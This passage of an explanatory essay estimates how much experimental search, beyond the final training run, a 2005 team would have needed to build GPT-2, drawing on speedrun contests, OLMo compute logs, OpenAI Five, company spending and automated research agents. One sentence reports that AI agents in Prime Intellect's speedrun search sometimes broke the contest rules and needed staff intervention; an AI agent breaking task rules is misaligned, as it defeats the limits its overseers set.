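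Some of that data advantage comes from how the models are tested. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had recommended, while nanochat is tested on questions about reasoning and knowledge. Byrnes points out that educational text should help more with such questions than with predicting ordinary writing. He also attributes some recent improvement to training text generated by existing AI models, and no model in 2005 could generate such text.

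The rebuilder also knows when to stop. GPT-2 scores 0.256525 on the set of 22 evaluations, and a nanochat run succeeds as soon as it beats that number. For his second record, Karpathy deliberately trained a 26-layer model for less time than would have been most efficient for its size, and it scored 0.2578. OpenAI's researchers had no such target in 2019, and had to decide how long to train without knowing what score to expect or what the model would be able to do.

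Karpathy later handed some of the search to an AI agent. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the agent tried about 700 changes to nanochat and found about 20 that helped a 12-layer model and still helped at 24 layers. Together, these cut the training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Somebody who downloads the improved program sees only those 20 changes, not the roughly 680 that Karpathy couldn't use. *train your own chatgpt*, by the software company Apidog, gives a more recent record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same rental price.

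### Crediting the architecture or the recipe

When a new architecture beats an old one, it has usually also been trained with newer methods. To find out how much of the improvement comes from the architecture, researchers have to train both with the same care.

At the small scale of Karpathy's digit recogniser, nearly all the improvement came from training methods. The 1989 network made 82 errors. The same architecture made 32 once Karpathy trained it in a modern way, and a miniature transformer did worse than that. If somebody had compared the 1989 network only with a modern one that made 32 errors, the newer architecture would have seemed responsible for the difference.

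For language models, the architecture mattered much more. GPT-2 uses the transformer architecture. The leading design before the transformer was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two experimentally in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025). As Byrnes summarises their results, replacing the LSTM with the transformer made a huge difference, and the advantage grew with the amount of compute. Five later refinements they examined, including a better learning rate schedule and better ways of splitting text into tokens, together gave an improvement of less than a factor of 1.5.

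The transformer, introduced in 2017, is therefore the most important entry in the architecture row for a claim that GPT-2 could have been built in 2005. Someone who imagines a 2005 team training a large network on text, and gives that team a transformer without saying so, has assumed that the team already had the hardest part. A fair version of the claim would estimate the cost of a training run with an LSTM, which was available in 2005.

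One of the most valuable corrections since GPT-2 concerned model size. Until 2022, developers generally made their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Byrnes suggests that this took years to notice because the mistake wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and because finding it meant training many large models to compare them. A rebuilder today can use a formula to get the right ratio of model size to text.

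### How much a description is worth

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100s as fast as possible. Every record comes with its code, so researchers can trace where improvements come from in unusual detail. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

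| Origin of the idea | Reduction in training time |
| --- | --- |
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from earlier work | 3.0× |
| Invented during the contest | 1.6× |

The factors multiply to roughly the total speed-up of 31. One person classified the ideas with an AI model's help, so the boundaries are debatable, but borrowed ideas clearly account for most of the speed-up. Many were simple to apply. According to Byrnes, one record came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the contestants use, which made training 9% faster. An early version of the contest program matched the accuracy of Karpathy's program with half as many tokens. The project description, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists a tripled learning rate among the changes. Karpathy had chosen the earlier rate in 2024, with that year's knowledge available to him, and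 it still left room for improvement.

Some of this knowledge is not in published papers. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account of the records set in the second half of 2025, notes that many of the latest improvements had appeared only in the contest's code. METR adds that the records leave out failed ideas.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) used the contest to measure how much a description of an improvement helps somebody reproduce it. In each of 19 tasks, an AI agent received the program that held one record and had to make it as fast as the next record holder. Some agents got no further information, while others got one or more of three kinds of hint: pseudocode (a program's steps without its exact syntax), a prose description, or a short text written like a research paper.

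The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered. If one record took 10 minutes and the next took 8, an agent that reached 9 minutes would score (10 − 9) ÷ (10 − 8) = 50%. Zhao and colleagues ran four AI models with five search methods and repeated each combination three times, for 6,840 runs in total. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini, generally the strongest of the four with hints. The ranges cover the five search methods.

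| Hint | Share of the speed-up recovered |
| --- | --- |
| None | Below 20% |
| Short paper | 12–25% |
| Prose description | 16–26% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| All three | 24–46% |

With pseudocode, o3-mini recovered at least twice as much as it did unaided. Prose and paper-like hints helped much less, if at all, which suggests that a published paper can leave much of the work undone. Karpathy had the same difficulty with the 1989 paper, which left out details. Instructions are also less useful to someone who can't carry them out. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

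The tasks also gave the agents a working program that lacked only one set of improvements, while inventors may be missing many pieces at once. Zhao and colleagues came closer to the inventors' situation when they gave o3-mini all three hints but made it build each improvement on its own previous attempt. The model recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

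These percentages understate what later agents can do, since the models date from early 2025. Some models' training data may also have included the winning programs, which would make the scores without hints too high as a measure of independent discovery. By March 2026, METR had counted four speedrun records credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that two agents had beaten the human record in a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimiser, the starting values and a few other settings. The agents needed about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time to cut the training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. Neither result came from a test with graded hints, so they don't show how much a description would help a current agent, but they do show that an agent can now improve on the human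 record without one, after a long search.

Improvements are also expensive for people to find. In a later analysis of the speedrun, METR (2026) estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement takes $2,500 of human labour. By comparison, a run at the March record of 1.43 minutes costs less than 60 cents, at $24 an hour for eight H100s.

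## What the search cost in recorded cases

The estimate that a search would have occupied BlueGene/L for four and a half years assumed that the search needed ten times as much computing as the final run. Few developers publish enough to check such a figure. In the cases on record, the search used anywhere from half as much computing as the final run to about 2,000 times as much, though much of that spread comes from people counting different things.

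The records are easier to compare as a single ratio, the search cost divided by the cost of the final run. If the final run took a share s of all the computing, then

search ratio = (1 − s) ÷ s,

so a final run that took 10% of the total followed a search nine times its size. The ratios below cover computing only and leave out the researchers' time.

### One system trained twice

In April 2019, an OpenAI system called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. It had learned by reinforcement learning, playing against itself and adjusting its network to favour actions that led to rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes that project and Rerun, a second system that the team trained from scratch once it knew the final design.

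OpenAI Five was trained in one long run. During that run, the team changed the network and the information it received, and Valve, the company behind Dota 2, released new versions of the game. Starting again after every change would have cost too much. Instead, the team used a process it called surgery, fitting the trained network into each new design while trying to preserve its skill, and then resumed training. In August 2018, for example, it doubled the size of the network's memory layer, which raised the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million. More than twenty surgeries worked, and many other attempts failed.

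| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing, in petaFLOP/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| The same in FLOP | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Calendar time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

Rerun needed about a fifth of the computing that OpenAI Five had used by the championship match. If the other 620 petaFLOP/s-days went into finding the design, the search ratio is about 4. A petaFLOP/s-day is the computing done in one day at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

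This comparison is close to a controlled experiment, because the same team trained both systems to play the same game and measured the computing the same way. People who rebuild a system usually also benefit from faster machines and better software, but Rerun's main advantage was having the final design from the first day.

Two remaining flaws in the comparison make the ratio too high. Some of OpenAI Five's extra computing went on keeping up with changes to the game, which isn't part of a search. Surgery also seems to have done some harm, since the network that went through it levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached. Two other flaws make the ratio too low. Rerun had overtaken OpenAI Five by the time the team stopped it, so matching the older system would have taken fewer than 150 petaFLOP/s-days. The figure for OpenAI Five also omits small studies, false starts and any training before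 the last restart, so Berner and colleagues warn readers not to rely heavily on it.

The figures also include only the chips that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went on playing the games that the network learned from. This omission makes the figures a poor guide to what either system cost, but it affects both systems, so the ratio between them should change less.

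Without surgery, the search would have been slower or narrower. Berner and colleagues naively estimate that retraining from scratch after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten, though they add that they would probably have made fewer changes in that case.

### Open records of language models

The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo language models, has published two unusually detailed accounts of its computing. The first, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), reports 813 development runs, including failed runs, hyperparameter searches, tests of different data mixtures, and small models trained to predict how larger ones would perform. The chips used 459 megawatt-hours in these runs and 913 in the final ones, for a search ratio of 0.5. Development took 680,000 of the 1.65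 million total chip-hours, for a ratio of 0.7.

The total for the final runs includes six unreleased models that the institute trained for internal experiments. Counting their 84 megawatt-hours as development would raise the energy ratio to about 0.66, so the search would still have used less energy than the final runs.

The low ratio has two likely causes. The OLMo models have an architecture similar to that of Llama, Meta's published model family, so the institute had a good design to start from. The institute also trained each model on up to 5.6 trillion tokens, and a long final run lowers the ratio without making the search cheaper. Developers often train small models for longer than is efficient because small models trained on more text are cheap to use afterwards.

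The second account covers Olmo 3, a later family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that development took 82.2% of the 8.34 million chip-hours, or 4.6 times as much as the final runs. They also break the total down by stage, starting with pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. The later stages use selected data, example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

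| Stage | Final runs, thousand chip-hours | Development, thousand chip-hours | Search ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 1,285 | 2,790 | 2.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 39 |
| Training on example answers | 21 | 278 | 13 |
| Training on comparisons | 2 | 65 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 1,297 | 11 |
| All stages | 1,485 | 6,850 | 4.6 |

Development rose from 41% of total chip time to 82%, which raises the search ratio from 0.7 to 4.6. The 2026 paper describes this as an increase from about 50% of total computing to 82%, but the 50% was a share of the final runs' energy.

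Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the increase to the longer training process, because developers have to find separate settings for each stage. A model with only a pretraining stage needs one major round of development, and theirs needed at least six. The extra stages can't be the whole explanation, since the ratio for Olmo 3's pretraining alone is three times the earlier overall ratio.

The division between stages is also inexact. The second row combines mid-training with experiments on mixing different kinds of data, and some of those experiments may have guided pretraining too. If all of that row's development belonged to pretraining, the pretraining ratio would be 4.1 instead of 2.2.

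These figures exclude the synthetic training data, which is text the institute generated with existing models. Generating it took about 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, so the hours are hard to compare. By the paper's estimate, this caused slightly more carbon emissions than all the final runs together. A rebuilder who downloads the finished dataset can skip both generating the data and running the experiments.

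Chip time overstates how much computation some stages used. During reinforcement learning, for example, the chips that update the network were idle about three-quarters of the time while other chips generated answers. But development also accounts for 80.9% of the chips' energy use, so the overall result doesn't depend on measuring chip time.

### A small model with a very large search

The search ratio can be far higher when the final run takes little compute. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the logs of LISA, a system for analysing the grammar of sentences. Training one model took 120 chip-hours. The whole project ran 4,789 jobs over 172 days and used 239,942 chip-hours, about 2,000 times as much. Some jobs crashed within three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days.

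At cloud prices, training one LISA model would have cost between $52 and $175, while all the jobs together would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000, about 2,000 times as much. That ratio can't apply to the largest models, because nobody could repeat a $100 million run thousands of times. But for an old system small enough to train in a few days, a cheap final run is weak evidence that the search was cheap.

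Strubell and colleagues also estimate that adapting LISA to a new dataset takes 24 jobs, or 2,880 chip-hours. The figure is useful for judging early-invention claims because even a team that has the recipe may have to retune it. A group in 2005 with GPT-2's settings but different training text might have needed several runs before one went well.

### Counting small trials as large ones

The same paper contains a much larger estimate, which turned out to be wrong, for the Evolved Transformer. Google researchers found this design by automated architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate designs, keeps the better ones and varies them to produce new candidates. The search took 979 million training steps in total.

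Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search would have taken 274,120 hours on a machine with eight chips and emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Their figure for hours matches the training speed of the larger version of the original transformer, which took 84 hours for 300,000 steps. At that speed, the search would have taken about 3,260 times as long as training one such model.

The search had in fact used small models. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021), which draws on Google's own measurements, explains that the program compared candidates on a reduced task and the researchers enlarged only the designs it found. The energy estimate was therefore 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. For Google, which had more efficient data centres, the emissions estimate was 88 times too high.

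The 2019 paper's second estimate, for Google's TPU chips, was much closer. It used the speed of a smaller model and came to 32,623 hours. According to Patterson and colleagues, the search ran on 200 of these chips for 6.8 days, or 32,640 chip-hours.

Anyone reconstructing a search from a published paper can make the same mistake by multiplying the number of experiments by the computing used in the final run. In the earlier example, 200 trial runs each used a twentieth of the final run's computing, so the search used as much computing as ten final runs, but this method would give 200.

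Even after the correction, the figure for the search is about 175 times the figure for the model it was meant to improve (3,260 divided by 18.7). But Google later used the same design in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Training Meena took 232 megawatt-hours, and the search had taken 7.5, or about 3% as much. The ratio therefore depends heavily on which final training run the search is compared with. Patterson and colleagues also mention a later project on automated design in which the exploration took roughly as many resources as the final training, a ratio of 1.

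They recommend that researchers measure and report how much computing they use instead of leaving others to estimate it afterwards. It is too late to do this for most past advances, so a historian has to estimate the computing from the number and size of the experiments in a paper, plus a guess about any the paper leaves out.

### What AI companies spend

Commercial developers rarely publish their experiments, but some of their spending is known. Denain and Wu (2026) compared spending at three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI. OpenAI's figures come from press reports about documents it showed investors. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

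| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Spending on research computing | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Other spending ÷ final runs | 9.4 | 3.4 | 7.1 |

The companies did not disclose what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated the costs for the models each company released. They generally worked from the FLOP for each run, as in the GPT-2 estimates, and assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They assumed utilisation of 15–35% for ordinary training and lower values for reinforcement learning. To allow for the delay between training and release, they matched each period of spending with models released about a quarter later.

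Each of these inputs is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest run in the period, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying all the low values gives a cost of about $130 million, and multiplying all the high ones gives $1.2 billion, more than twice the central estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs combined. Those extremes are unlikely because all the inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction.

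The $5 billion total is also partly an assumption. The press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, but the $1 billion was one year's portion of an expense that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would fall to about 8%.

These are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and machines sit idle while people debug. If OpenAI's other work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17.5% of the FLOP, and the ratio of other work to final runs would be 4.7 instead of 9.4.

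The other spending includes synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released, so not all of it is search cost. Some of it will have gone towards later models, and some may have led nowhere. The ratio of 9.4 therefore roughly indicates how much research accompanies a final run at such a company, but it probably overstates the cost of finding the recipe for the released models.

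The ratio for Olmo 3 lies between those of MiniMax and Z.ai, although it comes from logs of chip time for a single family of models. Similar results from two such different methods are some evidence that current developers spend several times as much on the rest of their research as on final runs, but they don't show that the same was true in 2005 or 2019.

### Whether followers search less

If knowing the recipe saves experiments, a company that follows the leaders should spend less on its search. Denain and Wu therefore expected final runs to take up a larger share of spending at MiniMax and Z.ai than at OpenAI. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that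 figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on them. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

Even with better data, the share of spending that went to search would be a poor test. A follower that spent a tenth as much as the leader on both its search and its final run would have the same share, even though its search cost 90% less. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion outside final runs, compared with $109 million at MiniMax and $189 million at Z.ai. But the Chinese companies were also building different and generally less capable models, so the gap doesn't measure what they saved by following. A fair test would compare the search costs of two developers that reached the same result, where one knew how the other had done it. OpenAI Five and Rerun are closer to that than any pair of companies.

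Other developers have nevertheless clearly followed some breakthroughs quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, including the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

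If both numbers are right, R1 took a tenth of the computing. But both are estimates of training alone and leave out the experiments that came before it, so the comparison can't show how much DeepSeek spent on its search or how much of OpenAI's search it avoided. Epoch AI itself thinks many claims about how cheaply DeepSeek trained R1 are overstated.

Developers can follow more cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on the output of a better one. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into smaller models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scores 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%. The cost of distilling R1 doesn't include the cost of developing it, which covers the search for its recipe.

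A distilled model is especially weak evidence that an advance could have come earlier, because it is trained on the outputs of a model that already has the new ability, and no such model existed before the advance.

### Applying the ratios to 2005

GPT-2 had only a pretraining stage, so the high ratios for Olmo 3's later stages don't apply to it. The most relevant ratios of search to final run are 0.7 in chip time from the 2025 account of the OLMo models, 2.2 to 4.1 for Olmo 3's pretraining, and about 4 for OpenAI Five. If GPT-2's final run had taken BlueGene/L 165 days, a search at these ratios would have taken another 4 to 22 months. Computing for the whole project would have cost roughly $16 million to $47 million, compared with $9 million to $10 million for the final run. A large government programme could have afforded this, and the search would have been much smaller than the tenfold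 one assumed earlier.

But every team in these records began with methods that already worked. The Allen Institute had the transformer and years of published advice on how to train it, while OpenAI built its Dota 2 system by scaling up existing reinforcement learning methods. A team in 2005 would have had to invent the transformer or find a way to do without it. The ratios measure the cost of turning a known approach into a good model, which may be the smaller part of an invention.

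The ratios could also be too high for 2005. Current developers run many experiments to improve models that already work, so that they can match or beat their competitors. The first team to train something like GPT-2 would have had no competitor to beat and could have stopped at a recipe that was good enough.

All of these records also come from projects that produced a finished system, and LISA even won a best-paper award. A team that gives up on an approach after two years has no final run to divide its search cost by, so it cannot appear in a table of search ratios.

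## Deciding which failed branches to count

Which failed branches to count depends on what the estimate is for. A historian may want to know the total effort behind an advance, including the two years that another team spent on an approach it gave up. Someone judging an early-invention claim wants to know how much effort the search would have taken the people the claim is about, starting from what they knew at the time. Two people can agree on every fact and still get totals that differ tenfold because they count different failures.

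### What to include

Suppose ten teams each test 20 candidate methods, and only one team finds a method that works. The winner's records show 20 tests, but the field made 200. The smaller number is correct as a count of the winner's own tests, but it is too low for a claim that a particular laboratory could have made the discovery in 2005, because nobody knew in advance which team would succeed. A laboratory with average luck should expect to need closer to 200.

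Counting the whole field's failures can overstate the work a single laboratory would have needed to do, because separate teams repeat one another's work. In Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, two AI agents working separately both tested NorMuon, a variant of the usual optimiser. One organised programme would have needed to test it only once. The count for a claim about one laboratory should therefore include only the field's distinct failures, but duplicates should be included when the claim is that somebody would have found the method.

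It is also hard to say which work counts as part of the search. In Dynomight's account, no grand plan led to large language models. Cheaper computing let people run more experiments, and good results attracted more researchers and money, which made further experiments possible. If that is right, many of the failed experiments that led up to GPT-2 came from people who weren't trying to build anything like it.

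A strict rule would count only attempts at the same goal. This is easy to apply, but it leaves out work that supplied an essential part. The transformer came from research on machine translation, so the strict rule would not count that research as part of the work behind GPT-2, although a team trying to build GPT-2 in 2005 would have had to do it themselves. The opposite rule, counting everything that taught somebody something useful, has no obvious stopping point.

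A better test is whether the recipe would have taken more resources or arrived later without the failed branch. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents improving three training programs over 1,197 trials. In one task, the code and the trained model together had to fit into 16 MB. Trial 587 improved the score but failed because it was 2,056 bytes over the limit. Trial 596 freed enough space for the same change and set a new best score. Trial 587 belongs in the count because trial 596 built on it.

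Shared tools and data raise a similar problem. Dividing the cost of a software library among everyone who used it, as a historian might, understates what a team would have to spend if nobody had written the library yet. For an early-invention claim, a tool that already existed costs only what the team would have paid to use it, and a missing tool costs as much as the cheapest adequate substitute. For example, OpenAI could use Reddit users' votes to select text at almost no cost, but a team in 2005 would have had to pay for some other way to select it.

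Researchers' time accounts for a larger share of the cost when experiments are small. In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR roughly estimated that the labour behind each further 1% improvement cost thousands of times as much as a run. With BlueGene/L, the hardware would have been the larger cost, at about $20 million, compared with $1.5 million a year for ten researchers at an assumed $150,000 each. Even so, an estimate should list person-years separately, because extra money doesn't immediately produce more people with the right skills.

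Automated searches need some human labour too. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents, but also when an agent broke the rules or spent too long on one method. An important early correction was telling the agents to keep improving on each new record instead of settling for any result below 3,500 training steps.

### Failures that nobody published

Published papers are a poor record of failed experiments. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% reported how many trials it took to find them.

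A list of completed experiments would also have gaps. Of the 1,197 trials run by Ning and colleagues' agents, 45 improved the program and 592 finished without improving it. The remaining 560, or 47%, crashed, ran over a limit or missed the required accuracy. Some of these probably took little time or compute, but somebody still had to find out what went wrong.

Card and colleagues found a way to estimate the size of an unreported search for good settings. They repeatedly trained BiDAF, a system that answers questions about a passage of text, with randomly chosen settings. From the results, they calculated that it would take 55 random trials, or 18 days on one chip, for the best one to match the published score on average. The original researchers didn't report how they chose their settings, but Card and colleagues suspect a combination of intuition and extensive tuning.

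The real number could be lower or higher than 55. People who tune by hand learn from each result, so they may need fewer trials than a random search. But they may also need more trials than a later reconstruction suggests, because whoever reconstructs the search already knows roughly where the good values are. When Card and colleagues reconstructed the search for four other models, they chose ranges around the published settings, which the original researchers didn't yet have, and the models needed between 2 and 20 trials.

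### A low figure and a high one

A reimplementation gives a low cost figure because it follows only the branch that worked. Karpathy matched GPT-2 for about $73, a figure Willison quotes, without having to repeat OpenAI's failures or those behind seven years of later improvements. Adding up the cost of the historical search gives a much higher figure, but it isn't a true upper limit, and an earlier invention could have cost more.

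One reason is that the historical search may have been lucky. One of the two agents in Prime Intellect's experiment, Anthropic's Claude Code, stopped partway through. When staff restarted it, it looked again at other contestants' published work and found Contra-Muon, an optimiser that became part of its record-setting program. Neither agent reliably checked for new public work during a run, so Claude Code might have missed one of its best ideas without the interruption.

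The search may also have been wasteful, in which case another team could have done it with less work. The agents sometimes tested a new optimiser without first adjusting the learning rate, and Prime Intellect suspects that this led them to abandon some promising ideas. OpenAI's agent, Codex, took 74 hours to get from NorMuon to a nearly identical method. The agents also rarely checked whether earlier additions were still useful. Removing harmful additions and readjusting some settings improved Claude Code's final record by about 20 steps.

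An earlier team would also have had worse tools. Dynomight's list of what was missing in 2005 includes the transformer, the Adam optimiser, layer normalisation (which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size) and modern tokenisers. Without them, each experiment would have been slower or less likely to succeed. The effort that went into the historical search is therefore best treated as one observation, which may be higher or lower than what a team in 2005 would have needed.

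### A model of the search

A simple model helps separate these effects. Let F be the cost of the final run. A team tests candidate recipes one after another. Each test costs a fraction s of F, and each candidate has the same chance p of working, regardless of earlier results. The team stops at the first success and then does the final run.

The chance that the first n candidates all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding these chances for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the expected number of tests:

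1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

Since each test costs sF,

expected total cost = F + sF/p.

The search ratio is then s/p. If one candidate in 200 works, the totals are:

| Cost of one test, as a share of the final run | Expected search cost | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2F | 3F |
| 10% | 20F | 21F |
| 100% | 200F | 201F |

The final run takes the same resources in every row, so a reimplementation that needs few resources can't show which row applies. Small tests can make the search feasible if they are informative enough to identify a good candidate.

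The number of tests a search needs varies widely around the average. With p = 1/200, about one search in twenty succeeds within 10 tests, half succeed within 139, and one in twenty needs about 600 or more. There is usually only one historical search to learn from, and even perfect records of it would leave p very uncertain. If researchers succeeded on their 200th test, a 90% confidence interval for the average number of tests would run from about 67 to 3,900.

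The formula also treats the recipe as one thing to find. If researchers can recognise each part of the recipe separately, they can search for one part at a time. If the parts help only in combination, the search is far longer. In the earlier example of five settings with six values each, tuning the settings one at a time takes at most 30 tests, while trying every combination takes 7,776.

Card and colleagues use the same reasoning to recommend how researchers should report results. Instead of giving only the best score, a paper should show the score that a team can expect after each number of trials. If V is the score from one random choice of settings, the chance that the best of n trials scores no more than v is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

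Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

summed over the possible scores v.

Card and colleagues compared two methods for judging the sentiment of sentences: logistic regression, an older statistical method, and a neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with up to ten trials, and the neural network overtook it with more. A team that could run only five trials would have had good reason to choose the older method, even though the neural network was better. Card and colleagues also mention an LSTM that another group had tuned for 1,500 rounds. A new architecture tuned for fewer rounds can be called better if it beats that LSTM, but if it loses, the LSTM's extra tuning may be the reason.

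### What changes when researchers learn from failures

The cost formula and the method of Card and colleagues both assume that the trials are independent. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a later analysis of that method, states the assumption that each trial is a separate draw from the same distribution. Random search satisfies this assumption, but using each result to choose the next experiment violates it.

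Learning can greatly shorten a search. Suppose exactly one of 200 candidates works. A team that never tests the same candidate twice needs 100.5 tests on average, compared with 200 for a team that picks at random from all 200 each time. If each result ruled out half of the remaining candidates, eight tests would be enough.

A team may also give up after repeated failures. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that their approach is hopeless, and that otherwise one candidate in 200 works. After 200 failures, Bayes' rule reduces the chance that the approach can work from 50% to 27%. They might reasonably stop, even if the next test would have succeeded. The cost formula leaves this out because it assumes that the team continues until it finds something.

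Ning and colleagues measured how much a record of earlier trials helped their agents. In the 16 MB task, ten agents with different specialities shared a log of one another's trials and results. They made 16 improvements in 200 trials, or one every 12.5 trials. A second group had the same specialities and starting program and could see the best score so far, but not the log. It made three improvements, or one about every 67 trials.

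Much of the difference came from repeating one kind of mistake. The best program already ran close to the evaluation time limit, and agents without the log had no reliable way to know this. They exceeded the limit in 61.5% of their trials, compared with 19% for agents that had the log. Each arrangement ran only once, so chance may explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that when researchers don't publish their failures, others in the field may repeat them several times.

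### How often experiments succeed

The chance of 1 in 200 is invented for the example. Recent automated searches provide measured rates, and the best known is Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026. In autoresearch, an AI agent edits a program of about 630 lines that trains a small language model. It trains the model for exactly five minutes, measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, keeps the change if the score improved, and starts again. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

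Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* includes two early charts. One shows 83 experiments on a single chip, with 15 kept results, and the other 276 experiments with a larger version on eight chips, with 29 kept. The nanochat search that tried about 700 changes took two days, according to Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026). *AutoScientists* (2026) gave the autoresearch task to teams of agents, which kept eight results from 75 experiments. The table leaves out the unmodified program where the source lists it among the kept results.

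| Search | Experiments | Improvements | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoresearch on one chip | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Autoresearch on eight chips | 276 | 29 | about 10% |
| Autoresearch for two days | about 700 | about 20 | 3% |
| AutoScientists | 74 | 7 | 9% |
| Ning and colleagues, all three tasks | 1,197 | 45 | 4% |

These rates are much too high to apply to a breakthrough. Every search started from a program that already worked well, and most successes were small. The 20 changes from the two-day search together cut the training time by only 11%. Ning and colleagues say that none of their agents' trials produced anything as new as the original transformer. When Prime Intellect required its agents to test only new ideas, the agents didn't improve on the starting program.

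The agents also had knowledge that nobody had in 2005. Some critics told Karpathy that he had merely rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good designs and settings. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that his agent was far more powerful than those methods because it could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. If he is right, the success rate depends partly on what other researchers have published, and an agent limited to the papers of 2005 would have done worse.

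The count of failed branches also depends on how success is defined. A change that helps during five minutes of training may not help in a longer run, so some of the changes in the early charts may have been useful only in five-minute runs. The 20 changes from the two-day search are better evidence because Karpathy also tried them on a larger model.

The success rate also falls as the program improves. In the 16 MB task, Ning and colleagues' agents found 16 improvements in the first 200 trials (8%) and 20 in the next 700 (about 3%). Someone who estimates p from early trials will underestimate how many trials the later improvements take.

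### How long the search takes

Testing several candidates at once saves calendar time. The chance that at least one of k candidates works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so the expected number of rounds is

1 ÷ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ).

For p = 1/200, this gives:

| Candidates tested at once | Expected rounds | Expected tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 20.5 | 205 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 226 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 316 |

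The number of tests rises because the team has already run the whole round when it finds a success. If each test takes a week, testing 50 candidates at once shortens the expected search from nearly four years to about a month but uses 13% more computing.

Running tests in parallel shortens the search only if there are enough machines. Fifty tests that share one supercomputer each get a fiftieth of it, so the search takes about as long as running them one after another. Sharing also causes delays. When Ning and colleagues went from one agent to ten, trials per hour rose from 2.26 to 18.15, about eight times as many rather than ten, because the agents had to wait for the same chips and log file.

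Some steps have to happen in sequence, however many machines there are. In the second of Ning and colleagues' tasks, which used a version of Karpathy's nanochat, trial 7 made part of the network run faster. Trial 20 depended on that speedup, because it used the time saved to train on more text, which gave the largest gain of the search. Later trials lengthened the training further, and trial 156 added a small change to the network's output.

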